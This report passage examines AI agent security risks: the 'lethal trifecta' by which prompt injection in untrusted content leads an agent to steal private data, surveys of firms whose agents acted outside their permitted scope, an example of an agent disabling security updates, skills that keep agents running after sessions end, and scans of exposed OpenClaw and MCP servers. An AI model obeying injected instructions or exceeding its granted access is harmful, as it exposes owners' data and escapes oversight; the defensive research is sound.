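The formula puts an upper limit on the number of flows between systems, but not on the danger. It leaves out flows within one system, such as forwarding one customer's email to another customer. It also counts every flow equally, though sending the customer list to a stranger is worse than copying a fitting date into the calendar.

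### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, identified the combination that lets an outsider steal data. Willison, the programmer who coined the term prompt injection, listed three ingredients:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could control
- a way to communicate with the outside world that could carry the data away

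An agent with access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out can read an attacker's instructions in that content, fetch the data and send it to the attacker. The theft fails if any one of the three is missing.

The kitchen firm's connections might look like this:

| Connection | Private data | Untrusted content | A way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the customer records | Yes | No | No |
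| Reading the mailbox | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sending email | No | No | Yes |
| Reading suppliers' websites | No | Yes | Yes |

An agent that can access websites can send out stolen information by including it in a request for a web page. Willison notes that loading an image, or showing the user a link to click, can be enough to leak it.

No connection in the table has all three ingredients, so the office manager could reasonably approve any of them alone. Together, the customer records and the suppliers' websites have all three. She might connect the records in March to look up addresses and the websites in June to compare hinge prices. To notice the combination in June, she would have to remember what she approved in March, because a request to read websites might not mention customer records.

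A connection's properties can also change after she approves it. If the customer records are in a folder where only staff save files, the folder contains no untrusted content. Once the agent starts saving suppliers' invoices there, the folder contains text that outsiders wrote, even though nobody has changed a permission.

Even a careful review of every flow could miss the problem. Suppose one system has private data, another has untrusted content and a third can send data out. This kind of theft is possible only when the agent is connected to all three. Ten systems contain 120 groups of three, which nobody will check one at a time. It is quicker to label each system with the ingredients it has and then check whether the agent has all three ingredients in total.

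One tool can also have all three ingredients. Willison cites GitHub's official MCP server, which could read public reports that anyone can file, open private code and publish proposed changes. He thinks MCP makes the problem more common because it encourages people to combine tools from different sources. Vendors had usually fixed such flaws in their own products by blocking the route by which data could leave, but no vendor controls a combination that a user puts together.

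The trifecta covers only data theft. An agent with no way to send data out can still delete files or pay a false invoice, so Meta's later Rule of Two also covers an agent's ability to change things. Li and colleagues describe a broader combination of properties in agents like OpenClaw, which read untrusted content, continue tasks without asking, accept extensions, and have access to files and credentials. They call these properties "individually manageable but jointly destabilizing".

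Willison wrote in June 2025 that an attacker could easily exploit an agent with all three elements of the trifecta. Newer models resist far more attacks, so the trifecta is now a better guide to what an attacker could take than to how often an attack would succeed.

### Longer tasks under the same permission

What an agent can do depends on its capability as well as its permissions. A weak agent with access to 20,000 emails might only be able to answer questions about a few of them. A more capable agent with the same token could read them all, work out which customers pay late and write to each one. This would help the office manager if she had asked for it, but an attacker could use the same ability against her. Her permission settings are the same for both agents, so reviewing them would not reveal the added risk.

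METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures how quickly this ability is growing. It gives agents tasks and estimates how long each would take a skilled person. It then fits a curve for each model, which in its basic form is

log[p / (1 − p)] = a − b log t

where p is the chance that the model completes a task, t is the time the task takes a person, and a and b are numbers that METR estimates from the results. The 50% time horizon is the value of t at which p is one half, which is where log t = a/b.

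In March 2025, AI models had a time horizon of about an hour, meaning they could finish tasks that take a person about that long. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months, which would be about tenfold growth in a year. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

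METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a time horizon describes a task's difficulty, and that agents usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do. A horizon of a working week therefore does not mean that an agent can work alone for a week. By definition, the agent is also expected to fail half the time on tasks of that length. Some tasks of a given length are consistently easy for a model and others consistently hard. When GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, it always completed about a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

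The tasks also differ from most office work. They come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR designed them to be self-contained, with clear criteria for success. METR compares its agents to a new hire or freelance contractor, not to an employee who knows the firm. The office manager knows, for example, which supplier always sends an invoice twice, but a METR task that depended on that fact would have to state it.

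The difference may be large. Faisal reports that the investor Ramez Naam calculated real-world horizons from data that OpenAI and Google DeepMind published about their own work. At an 80% success rate, Naam put the horizon at about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times higher, respectively.

The growth rate is more certain than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reanalysed METR's results to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Faisal notes that most of the human times in the new collection are estimates.

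The same proportional increase in time horizon can also represent different amounts of progress. Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI, so extending the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

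METR's evidence about software is the most relevant to access. An agent such as OpenClaw can run any command on its owner's computer, and what it can do with that permission depends directly on its skill with software. Two years ago, an agent might have used the permission to rename some files. An agent that can complete a day's programming could use it to write and install new programs, including ones that connect to other systems. The time horizon is weaker evidence about permissions such as reading a calendar, where skill makes less difference.

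### Whether more capable agents are more careful

More capable models may also use their access more carefully. They misunderstand fewer requests and are better at recognising when an invoice contains instructions that its sender had no authority to give. Developers have begun to rely on this. In 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code on several plans. In this mode, a model reviews actions so that the user does not have to approve each one. Willison takes the change as a sign that Anthropic is very confident in auto mode.

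Whether the owner ends up safer depends on how much more access the agent gets. Suppose the kitchen firm's agent has a 5% chance each year of a serious failure, which could cost up to $2,000. The expected annual loss is then at most $100. If a better model reduces the chance to 1%, and the agent's access and the maximum damage stay the same, that figure falls to $20. But if the improvement leads the office manager to connect the bank account, and a failure could now cost $20,000, it rises to $200, double the original figure.

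She might well do this, because a better agent is more useful with more access. The calculation also assumes that the maximum damage depends only on permissions. If the better model could do more harm with the same permissions, she would gain less from its reliability even if she connected no more systems.

Time horizons cannot show how careful an agent is, because they measure whether it completes a task, not whether it used more access than it needed. The judgement tasks in METR's latest evaluation come a little closer to measuring care. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models had to design new evaluations for METR's researchers, who considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. On the design task, newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline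 above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier.

Designing an evaluation is very different from deciding whether to act on a customer's email, and METR had only a few such tasks. Still, its results suggest that owners should not infer good judgement from an agent's success at programming. Judgement about access may be especially hard to train, because nobody can automatically check whether an agent should have opened a file.

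A more capable agent can also be better at finding harmful ways to do what its owner asked. The Directorate gives the example of an agent told to keep a system running as much as possible, which might disable security updates because they require restarts. A more capable model might find a way to disable them that a weaker one would have missed, unless it was careful enough to infer that nobody wanted this, or its permissions prevented it from changing the update settings.

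## What surveys of companies and studies of developers report

In 2025 and 2026, several companies that sell security products surveyed large firms about their AI agents. Many of the firms lacked basic controls, such as a list of their agents or a record of what each one did. The surveys are weaker evidence about why the controls were missing and whether the problem is getting worse. Two small studies, one of software engineers and one of cybersecurity students, come closer to measuring expertise than the surveys do.

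### The main surveys

The networking and security company Cisco (2026) reports that 83% of organisations planned to deploy agents at the start of 2025, while only 29% felt ready to use them securely. An October 2025 press release also gives the 83% figure, but puts the share "fully equipped to control and secure AI agents" at 31% (Cisco, 2025). Cisco's *AI Readiness Index* (2025), which presents the same survey as the press release, gives 29% as the share fully equipped to detect or prevent threats specific to AI. The 29% in Cisco (2026) may therefore describe AI security in general rather than agents.

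Gravitee (2026), which sells software for managing agents, reports that 88% of firms had experienced or suspected an agent-related incident within a year. Another figure attributed to Gravitee, that 82% of executives are confident in their policies, is not in its press release and deserves little weight without the question's wording or the sample. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) gives the main results of a survey that the analyst firm Enterprise Management Associates (EMA) ran for the security vendor Cequence.

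*AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) describes an October survey about how much authority firms give AI. The trade magazine 24x7 covers a survey by Apono, an access management vendor, about firms that are slowing deployment. Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026) and NeuralTrust's *The State of AI Agent Security 2026* (2026) are more useful than most because they include the survey questions. NeuralTrust's report has the same title as Gravitee's but describes a different survey.

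| Survey | Who answered | Question (exact wording in quotation marks) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco, published October 2025 | 8,000 senior IT and business leaders at organisations with over 500 employees | Do you plan to deploy agents? Are you fully equipped to control and secure them? | 83% plan to; 31% are equipped |
| Gravitee's *AI agents blamed for security incidents at 9 in 10 healthcare firms*, December 2025 | 750 technology leaders in the US and UK, at firms with 250 or more employees | Have you experienced or suspected an agent-related security or privacy incident in the past year? | 88% |
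| EMA for Cequence, published 2026 | 202 IT and security leaders at organisations with 1,000 or more employees that are deploying or evaluating agents | Has an agent acted outside its intended scope or authorised access? | 65% |
| October 2026 survey in Zorz, with comment from the security company Illumio | 1,100 IT and security decision-makers | Does AI now take actions that needed human approval a year ago? Can you see and audit every action an agent takes? | 70%; 49% |
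| Apono, 2026, in 24x7 | Cybersecurity leaders; no sample size given | Have security and data concerns slowed agent projects, added reviews or reduced their scope? | 98% |
| Okta, March 2026 | 292 executives and 492 office workers in seven countries | Has the organisation had "any AI-related security issues or close calls" in the past year? | 58% of executives |
| NeuralTrust, August–September 2025 | 164 security and data leaders | "Has your organization experienced a security incident related to AI agents?" | 19.5% |

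A firm would count toward the 70% in the October survey even if the only thing its agent could now do without approval was reschedule a meeting. Only about three in ten firms would let an agent run a security investigation or change a live system without anyone checking.

Apono's 98% is also a broad category, combining the 77% who reported moderate slowdowns or extra scrutiny with the 21% who reported significant delays or a reduced scope. EMA's results suggest a smaller effect. About 30% of agent pilots had stalled or ended, and security concerns were a major factor in 48.5% of those cases, or roughly 15% of all pilots. Even so, both surveys show that some firms hold back when they are worried about security, as Choi's model predicts.

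The Cisco, Gravitee and EMA surveys excluded small firms, so the kitchen firm could not have taken part in them. Okta's survey included companies of all sizes.

### Why subtracting the percentages misleads

Cisco reports that 83% of organisations plan to deploy agents and 29% are ready. If the same respondents answered both questions, at least 54% plan to deploy agents without being ready.

If 83% of organisations plan to deploy agents and 29% feel ready, then between 54% and 71% plan to deploy without feeling ready. The share is 54% if every organisation that feels ready also plans to deploy. It rises to 71% if the 17% without plans all feel ready, because then only 12% both plan to deploy and feel ready.

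More generally, if P% of firms do something and R% have a safeguard, the percentage that do it without the safeguard is at least P − R, or zero if P − R is negative, and at most the smaller of P and 100 − R.

| Survey | Does this | Has this safeguard | Share that does it without the safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco, 2026 report | Plans to deploy agents: 83% | Feels ready to use them securely: 29% | 54–71% |
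| Cisco, 2025 press release | Plans to deploy agents: 83% | Fully equipped to secure them: 31% | 52–69% |
| October survey in Zorz | Lets AI act where it needed approval a year ago: 70% | Can audit every action: 49% | 21–51% |
| EMA for Cequence | Is confident that agents have no excess access: 94% | Gives agents least privilege: 33% | 61–67% |

EMA's range is narrow because almost everyone surveyed was confident. The October range is so wide that the problem could affect anywhere from a fifth to half of firms.

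These ranges don't hold if the questions went to different groups. If Cisco asked only organisations with plans whether they were ready, the share of all surveyed organisations planning to deploy without being ready would be 71% of 83%, or 59%. If the two figures came from surveys of different kinds of organisation, they could not be combined to estimate that share. This is a real possibility because the origin of the 29% figure is unclear.

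If the same organisations answered both questions, the true figure is probably in the lower part of Cisco's range. Among the 13% of organisations that Cisco rates most ready for AI, 96% planned to deploy agents and 75% were fully equipped to secure them, both above the overall figures. Plans to deploy agents and readiness to secure them therefore seem to go together. An organisation that plans to deploy next year may also finish its security work before it does.

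### Incidents, suspicions and close calls

The share of firms that report trouble ranges from 19.5% in NeuralTrust's survey to 88% in Gravitee's. The wording of the questions probably explains much of the difference. NeuralTrust asked about security incidents related to agents. Gravitee also asked about suspected incidents and privacy, while Okta asked about close calls and included all kinds of AI. In the October survey, three in four firms had seen at least one AI-related security issue or warning sign. Nearly half reported an agent-related incident in a survey that the security vendor Zenity commissioned from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body.

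Reports of suspected incidents can be informative, because a firm with poor logs may never be able to confirm one. But in Gravitee's figure, a false alarm has the same weight as the theft of a customer list.

The share of respondents in EMA's survey who had an incident depends heavily on whether near misses count. According to TechInformed, 29% reported an incident with measurable impact and 36% reported a near miss that someone caught in time. Near misses make up more than half of the combined 65%, and some of them may be cases in which a control worked.

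Firms do not seem to treat every case of an agent exceeding its intended permissions as an incident. In the Cloud Security Alliance's Zenity survey, only 8% of respondents said their agents never did this, but about half reported no incident.

The lower figures also have problems. In NeuralTrust's survey, 46% of organisations had not started using agents. If every incident occurred at the other 54%, which had at least a pilot, the rate among them would be about 36%. Firms also cannot report incidents they have not noticed, and 47% of EMA's respondents had no reliable list of their agents.

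### How firms rate themselves

Respondents rate their security more highly on general questions than on questions about particular controls. In the October survey, 84% said they could see how AI systems accessed their data and systems, but only 49% could audit every action. Among the firms EMA surveyed, 94% were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no excess access, but only 34% checked an agent's authorisation when it acted. Just over 46% could not easily produce a full record of one agent's activity over the previous month.

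Confidence in detecting problems varies even more. Of the executives Okta surveyed, 95% were confident that they could detect AI acting outside its intended scope. In the Zenity survey, 16% of respondents had high confidence in detecting threats specific to agents. Gadgets Magazine's *CISCO REPORT* (2026) reports that 59% of Philippine organisations in a later Cisco survey were very confident that they could detect and respond to a compromised agent. The surveys differ in wording and samples, so these figures are a poor guide to actual skill.

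Okta also found that 90% of executives were confident in their view of the AI tools in use, while 52% of workers had used one without approval. This suggests that many executives are overconfident, but the executives and workers may not have worked at the same companies. The share of workers using unapproved tools ranged from 31% in France to 67% in the US.

The sponsors sell remedies for the problems that their surveys describe. Okta, which sells identity management, finds weak identity controls, and Apono, which sells access management, finds that poor access controls hold firms back. A sponsor can influence the results through its choice of questions and headlines without falsifying any answers. NeuralTrust says in its summary that 72% of enterprises "have implemented or are scaling AI agents", but its own chart shows only 54%, even with pilots included: 10% in production, 4% scaling across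 departments and 40% running pilots.

Survey sponsors with a commercial interest do not always exaggerate the speed of deployment. Apono, for example, argues for better access controls by showing that their absence slows firms down. Still, none of the named sponsors in the main table is a statistical office or a university, which could draw firms at random from a business register and would have no product to sell.

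### Whether missing knowledge is the cause

The surveys cover missing controls much more than missing knowledge. The *Cybersecurity Readiness Index* (Cisco, 2025) reports that 45% of respondents thought their organisation had the internal resources and expertise to assess AI security comprehensively. This figure combines resources with expertise, so an organisation could fall short because it lacked money or staff, even if its existing staff knew enough.

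Other answers point to poor organisation. In Cisco's *Relentless Defense* (2026), six in ten of 8,000 security practitioners said that fixing an organisational problem, such as disconnected teams, fragmented data or skill gaps, would have helped most in their last incident. *AI Agent Adoption Creates Risk as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace* (Palmer, 2026) reports that 38% of 2,050 IT operations and engineering staff surveyed said nobody had clear responsibility for monitoring AI. Even a firm with many experts could leave an agent unmonitored if each team assumed another was monitoring it.

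Workers also use unapproved AI tools for convenience. Among those in Okta's survey who used such tools, 80% said it was easier to use their own accounts and 57% said approval was too slow or difficult. Only 6% said they had not known they needed approval, so most apparently knew the rule, though they may not have understood the risk.

Firms can also know what would help and still not do it. Most respondents in the October survey agreed that limiting AI's access matters more than predicting every threat, but only a quarter chose explicitly defining an agent's permissions as one of their two main controls, making it the least chosen option. Raghu Nandakumara of Illumio told Zorz that it is hard to define what a new agent should be allowed to do, and that nobody wants to disrupt a useful workflow. A lack of expertise partly explains the first problem but not the second.

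### Whether the gap is widening

Few of the surveys repeat a question from one year to the next. Osterman Research's *The State of AI 2026* (2026), commissioned by the data-management company AvePoint, comes closest to doing so. It reports that the share of organisations that could not tell whether employees were using unsanctioned AI tools rose from 6.3% in 2025 to 17.6% in 2026. In 2026, 21.1% could not tell whether employees were using unsanctioned agents.

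AvePoint's *The State of AI 2026* (2026) reports 750 respondents responsible for information management, data security or AI programs. If the 2025 sample was similar in size, the rise is too large to be chance, but a change in who answered could explain some of it. The question also concerns whether organisations know what employees are using, not how much expertise they have, so some that wrongly thought they knew in 2025 may simply have become more realistic.

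The other comparisons over time are weaker. Darktrace's *State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) found that 37% of security leaders said their organisation had a formal AI policy, slightly fewer than the year before. Okta reports progress, from 10% of organisations in 2025 to 53% in 2026, but the 2025 figure is for a well-developed strategy for managing non-human identities and the 2026 figure is for a strategy for deploying AI. Respondents to the October survey were asked directly about change over a year, so the 70% figure is some evidence that agents are gaining authority. However, they answered from memory, and the survey did not measure whether their knowledge had grown as well.

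Comparing different surveys would be even worse. NeuralTrust's 19.5% and Gravitee's 88% come from surveys only a few months apart, and the difference is not good evidence that incidents more than quadrupled in that time.

### Engineers who knew about security but did not ask for it

In *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 professional software engineers about security, then watched 14 of them do a coding task with Gemini CLI, a Google agent that can write code and run commands. The other engineer declined the task. Participants could choose to add a feature, start a new project or fix a bug, and one did all three. The instructions did not mention security.

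None of the 14 engineers included a security requirement in the first prompt, even though some had just described the relevant risks in the interview. (Elsewhere, the paper says that 12 of the 14 left it out.) Only two found security problems that the task had not mentioned. One, who had about 18 months' experience, noticed that the agent's code would let any user change another user's profile. The other asked the agent whether any security concerns remained, and it raised one he had not thought of.

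Knowledge helped the engineer who spotted the profile problem, but engineers with similar knowledge did not ask the agent to write secure code. Teaching people about risks may therefore not be enough. Bappy and colleagues blame the tools' design, which encourages users to describe what the code should do and leave security for later. They cite an earlier experiment by Serafini and colleagues, in which security prompts and warnings reduced developers' use of insecure AI-generated code.

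The interviews also revealed gaps in what engineers knew about the agents. One engineer with four years' experience realised only during the session that the agent could run scripts on his computer, which alarmed him. Another had removed an agent's permission to write files after it repeatedly made changes he didn't want. Engineers like him had worked out their own precautions without guidance from their employers.

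Experience did not predict who would find the security problems, but the study could hardly have detected such an effect because nobody had more than five years' experience, and two of the engineers in the "pre-AI" group had only two years. The researchers recruited partly through participants' contacts and had no comparison group working without AI, so they cannot show that AI caused the engineers to neglect security.

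Talking about security first should have made the engineers more careful than usual. But the code would not be used, and one engineer said he would not have been satisfied with the same result at work. The agent also ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and newer models may add more protections without being prompted.

### Students deciding whether to trust a skill

Wen, Chinn and Bai (2026), in *An Experience Report on Teaching Students to Evaluate AI Agent Skills*, studied the decision whether to install a skill, which the kitchen firm's office manager might face. They ran a class activity with 12 undergraduates and 10 graduate students in cybersecurity-focused courses. The students had learned to use AI to build web applications but had not studied agents or skills in earlier courses.

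Each student examined three useful skills with harmless scripts. The risks were in the written instructions and settings:

- A skill that saved assignment reminders wrote them into its own instruction file, where they could influence the agent in later sessions.
- A maintenance skill let the agent act without asking for consent each time.
- A skill that checked a to-do list kept the agent running after the session ended.

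The students recommended approving the skill, requiring changes or rejecting it. They then ran a security scanner and reconsidered their recommendation.

In class, students who found nothing wrong with a script tended to conclude that the whole skill was safe. Before the class, seven of the 11 students who completed both surveys said they would rely on other people's judgement, such as reviews or the software's source, and five said they would check whether the software asked for too much access. Only one mentioned reading a skill's instructions.

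After the activity, six said they would check how the agent behaves as well as how the code runs. Average confidence in deciding what should happen before installation rose from 3.3 to 4.4 on a five-point scale. Ten said the scanner added to their own inspection. One did not realise, until the scanner flagged it, that a setting would keep the agent running in the background.

Wen and colleagues did not collect the worksheets, so they cannot say how many recommendations were right or whether the students improved. The students' confidence is a poor substitute for that evidence, because before the activity they were most confident about the final decision, even though most of them had not thought of reading the instructions. Half the class did not complete both surveys, and there was no comparison group. All three skills needed changes, so a student who always chose that option would have done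 well without being able to recognise a safe skill.

The students could already read code and reason about access control, but they still needed help to see what they were authorising. The office manager would have less training. However, the risky instructions were in ordinary English, next to a line or two of settings, so she could find some of these problems without reading code if someone told her where to look.

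## What scans of deployed agents and their settings find

Unlike surveys, scans do not depend on anyone's memory or confidence, but they cover only what outsiders can see. If the kitchen firm's agent runs on the office manager's own computer and accepts no outside connections, a scan of the internet will not find it, even if it has many permissions.

### Settings in public repositories

Programmers often keep an agent's settings with their code in a repository, a shared project folder. Anyone who copies the repository also gets the agent's instructions, skills, tools and permissions. *Scanning the Harness* (Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,171 public GitHub repositories.

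The researchers, who work at the software company Red Hat, started with 9,295 candidates found through GitHub's topic labels, mentions of agent settings in project descriptions, thirty public lists and several plug-in marketplaces. They removed 3,065 with no agent components, 1,633 with only written instructions and 1,322 with a single type of component and fewer than five skills. They removed another 104 because of duplication, failed scans or a final check. That left 2,660 "setups", which combine at least two types of component, and 511 collections of skills.

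This method favours projects that advertise their agent tools and excludes private company settings. The percentages therefore describe these repositories, not agents in general.

| Finding | What it means | Setups | Collections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Package version not fixed | The settings name the software for an MCP server but not which version to install | 260 (9.8%) | 0 |
| Broad execution grant | The agent may run any command, or use a very powerful program, without asking | 67 (2.5%) | 0 |
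| Broad preapproval in a skill | The skill lets the agent use powerful tools without asking | 101 (3.8%) | 19 (3.7%) |
| Subagent without a description | Some programs will ignore the subagent | 22 (0.8%) | 0 |
| Skill without a header | The skill may not work in every agent | 60 (2.3%) | 18 (3.5%) |
| Skill without a description | As above | 4 (0.2%) | 0 |

Kapner and colleagues count the first three categories as security exposures, and 409 setups (15.4%) had at least one. Including the other three categories, which are mostly formatting problems, brings the total to 475 (17.9%).

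An unfixed version is risky because the software can change while the settings stay the same. If an attacker took over a package and published a harmful version, an agent could install it without anyone approving a change. The 260 repositories that left a version unfixed are 9.8% of all setups, but 24.5% of the 1,063 that had any MCP configuration. Similarly, the 67 broad execution grants are 2.5% of all setups, but 12.6% of the 533 that had the type of file where such grants appear.

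These results suggest a smaller problem than the surveys do, but the scan checked for something much narrower. In EMA's survey, only a third of firms gave their agents least-privilege access, while just 6.2% of the scanned setups had a broad grant in their settings or a skill. A setup could pass every check in the scan and still give its agent a token for every mailbox in the company.

The researchers also corrected an error in their scanner. It treated unrestricted use of "find", a program that searches for files, as permission to run anything, because find can also start other programs. But Claude Code does not automatically approve find commands that do this. A second program the team wrote to check the scanner had the same error, so comparing their results did not reveal it. Correcting the error removed 62 findings and reduced the share of setups with any of the six problems from 18.9%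 to 18.3%. A review of individual cases then reduced the share to 17.9%.

The choice of categories affected the results more than the error did. The scanner originally checked for 31 types of problem and flagged 25.5% of setups. One researcher reviewed the findings by hand and agreed with the recorded labels 93.3% of the time, but only 70.7% on cases that needed a model's judgement. Nobody reviewed the repositories that the scanner passed, so the number of missed problems is unknown.

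A setting in a file does not prove that anyone is exposed. The agent program has to interpret the setting as the researchers expect, and somebody has to run an agent with it. The owner may have published the project and never used it, or may run the agent in a sandbox with no credentials. Another rule may still require approval. Kapner and colleagues checked in the documentation how programs interpret the settings, but did not measure what happened when people used those settings.

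An experimental check in the same study flagged six repositories where an agent seemed able to send credentials over the internet. The warnings were misleading, because one repository involved no credentials and the other five used a key normally, with the service that had issued it.

### How many OpenClaw installations were exposed

Published counts of OpenClaw installations on the public internet range from 88 to more than 600,000. Most count reachable installations, meaning those that answer a connection from outside. Fewer installations let anyone who connects use them without authentication, and some run a version with a known vulnerability.

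*Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026), a study of OpenClaw's security problems, quotes an early figure of "900+" from a public report. The figure probably dates from late January, when a researcher found hundreds of exposed control interfaces, according to MITRE (2026), a US research organisation. HackingPassion describes what seems to be the same search, in which eight installations were completely open, 47 had working authentication and the rest were somewhere in between. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a literature survey, nevertheless describes the 900 as having no authentication.

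Security companies produced most of the later counts, using different methods:

- Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* searched for web pages with the title of OpenClaw's control panel.
- Cruz, in *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, reports scans by the security company Bitsight, which checked OpenClaw's default port (a numbered entry point on a computer) every day.
- SecurityScorecard's *Beyond the Hype* matched the small icon that a browser displays for the control panel. *More than 135,000 OpenClaw instances exposed to internet in latest vibe-coded disaster* gives a later figure from the same company.
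- Modat looked for computers that announced OpenClaw on the network, then tested whether their control panels were accessible.
- Cato Networks (2026) used Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices.
- VentureBeat reported a search on Censys that Cato's Etay Maor ran during an interview. CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026) describes another Censys search a week later.
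- fanweixiao, in *OpenClaw Security Exposure Watchboard*, summarises a public list of installations.

| Date in 2026 | Source | Count | What it counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–27 January | Cruz | Almost 1,000 | Different installations seen since the start of the year |
| 28 January | Modat | 88 | Accessible control panels, from 1,487 computers announcing OpenClaw |
| 31 January | Censys | 21,639 | Reachable control panels, by page title |
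| 27 January–8 February | Cruz | Over 30,000 | Different installations seen on at least one day |
| Early February | SecurityScorecard | 40,214 | Reachable installations, by icon |
| February | *More than 135,000 OpenClaw instances* | Over 135,000 | SecurityScorecard's running total |
| 25 February | Cato Networks | Over 45,000 | Reachable installations, according to Shodan |
| 24 March | VentureBeat | Almost 500,000 | Results of one live search |
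| 31 March | CyberDesserts | 63,070 | Installations that Censys had identified and recently contacted |
| Undated | fanweixiao | 605,904 | Installations listed as reachable |

None of these figures measures how many installations lacked authentication. Censys found that most of the installations it could reach required a token. According to Cruz, owners could turn off authentication in the earliest versions, but the first release under the name OpenClaw required a password or token. That release accepted a single letter as a password, so some of the password-protected installations would have been easy to break into.

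SecurityScorecard found that 15,200 installations, or 35.4%, appeared to have flaws that would let an attacker run programs on the owner's computer. OpenClaw's developers had fixed the three flaws the company lists by January 29, so these owners had probably not updated. The control panels of 78% of installations still used one of the project's earlier names, so the company inferred that most installations were out of date. Conscia cites a smaller but more reliable count of vulnerable installations from a separate study, in which the researcher Maor Dayan found 42,665 exposed installations and actively verified that 5,194 of them, about 12%, were vulnerable.

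The scans understate the danger in one respect, because an internet scan can't count agents that accept connections only from their own computers. One of the three flaws could give an attacker control of such an agent if its owner clicked a malicious link.

The half-million figure is weak evidence. A week after Maor's search, CyberDesserts got 63,070 from the same search engine, Censys. The count is very unlikely to have fallen 87% in a week, so the two searches probably used different criteria. CyberDesserts published its query, which counted only software that Censys had recognised and had scanned since March 30. VentureBeat did not publish Maor's query. The 63,070 is therefore the better estimate for late March. VentureBeat also lists the half-million beside SecurityScorecard's 15,200, but that figure was about six weeks older, so dividing 15,200 by the half-million would not give the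 vulnerable share.

SecurityScorecard's figures are hard to reconcile with each other. It reports 42,900 unique internet addresses, but also says that removing duplicates from more than 40,000 icon matches left 4,574 unique addresses with full network details.

The companies also disagree about why so many installations were reachable. SecurityScorecard blames OpenClaw's default settings, which it says accepted connections from anywhere. Censys says the default accepted only local connections. Cruz describes a setup wizard that offered a choice, and says owners who chose wider access got an error message and had to override a protection before the agent would work over the internet. If Cruz is right, many owners removed a safeguard so they could reach their agent from anywhere. Others may never have made the choice, since many installations ran at a few hosting companies and SecurityScorecard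 suspects that people were reusing insecure templates.

### Authentication on MCP servers

For *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 28,715 possible MCP servers from two search engines and sent each a standard opening message. Of these, 7,973 replied as live MCP servers. Two researchers checked a random sample of 100 and found one false positive.

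| Authentication | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| Fixed token or key | 2,312 | 29.00% |
| OAuth, a standard way for a user to log in and approve a program's access | 2,428 | 30.45% |

Zhou and colleagues examined a random selection of the open servers and found that most were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data, so the 40.55% is a poor estimate of how many servers put real data at risk. But one server, which a company had meant to be internal, let anyone who could connect search more than 5,000 customer records with names, email addresses, phone numbers and home or business addresses.

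Authentication can also be flawed. The researchers tested 119 of the servers that used OAuth and found at least one flaw in each, 325 in all. These 119 were not a random sample of the 2,428, because the researchers could test only servers that let new programs register automatically. They also excluded 316 servers that strict company access controls kept them from testing, and these may well have been among the best protected.

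*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) reports that 91.8% of 414 servers lacked OAuth. A server without OAuth can still require authentication. In Zhou and colleagues' data, about 70% of servers lacked OAuth, but many of those used a fixed token or key.

Padilla also reports 687 tools that could run commands without access controls. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* reports the same number of services offering control of a system in April 2026, so Padilla's figure may not be an independent measurement. Censys read the servers' tool descriptions but did not try to use the tools. One server that seemed to be leaking a company's production keys was probably a honeypot, a decoy that researchers set up to attract attackers.

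TrendAI's *Update on Exposed MCP Servers* examined the code of more than 19,000 MCP servers and found that 48% recommended storing passwords and keys in insecure files, often as plain text. Even an owner who followed those instructions carefully would have an insecure server.

### What skills can do and what they declare

Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Maliciousness*, measured what skills could do with an agent's permissions. They examined 6,309 listings from two marketplaces, ClawHub and skillsmp, between July 28 and August 25, 2026. They deliberately left out the most popular skills, which already receive scrutiny, and those that nobody used. A language model read all the files in each skill and recorded what it might do:

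| Ability | Share of skills |
|---|---|
| Run shell commands | 50% |
| Read files | 35% |
| Write files | 31% |
| Send data over the network | 31% |
| Access credentials | 13% |

These abilities can be legitimate; a skill that files invoices, for example, has to read and write files. The researchers judged that about a quarter of the skills create serious exposure, but that only about one in twenty are suspicious or malicious.

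A user has little chance of seeing any of this before installing a skill. Authors can list the tools a skill uses, but only 770 of the 6,061 skills with a readable header included a list, and 59% of those lists left out something the skill could do. Authors on ClawHub were about twice as likely to list tools as those on skillsmp, but 88% of their lists were incomplete, compared with 31% on skillsmp.

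The list names the tools the agent can use without asking for approval, but the office manager could also easily mistake it for a limit on what the skill can do. In at least one major agent, every other tool remains available, so a short list may mean more approval requests without reducing access.

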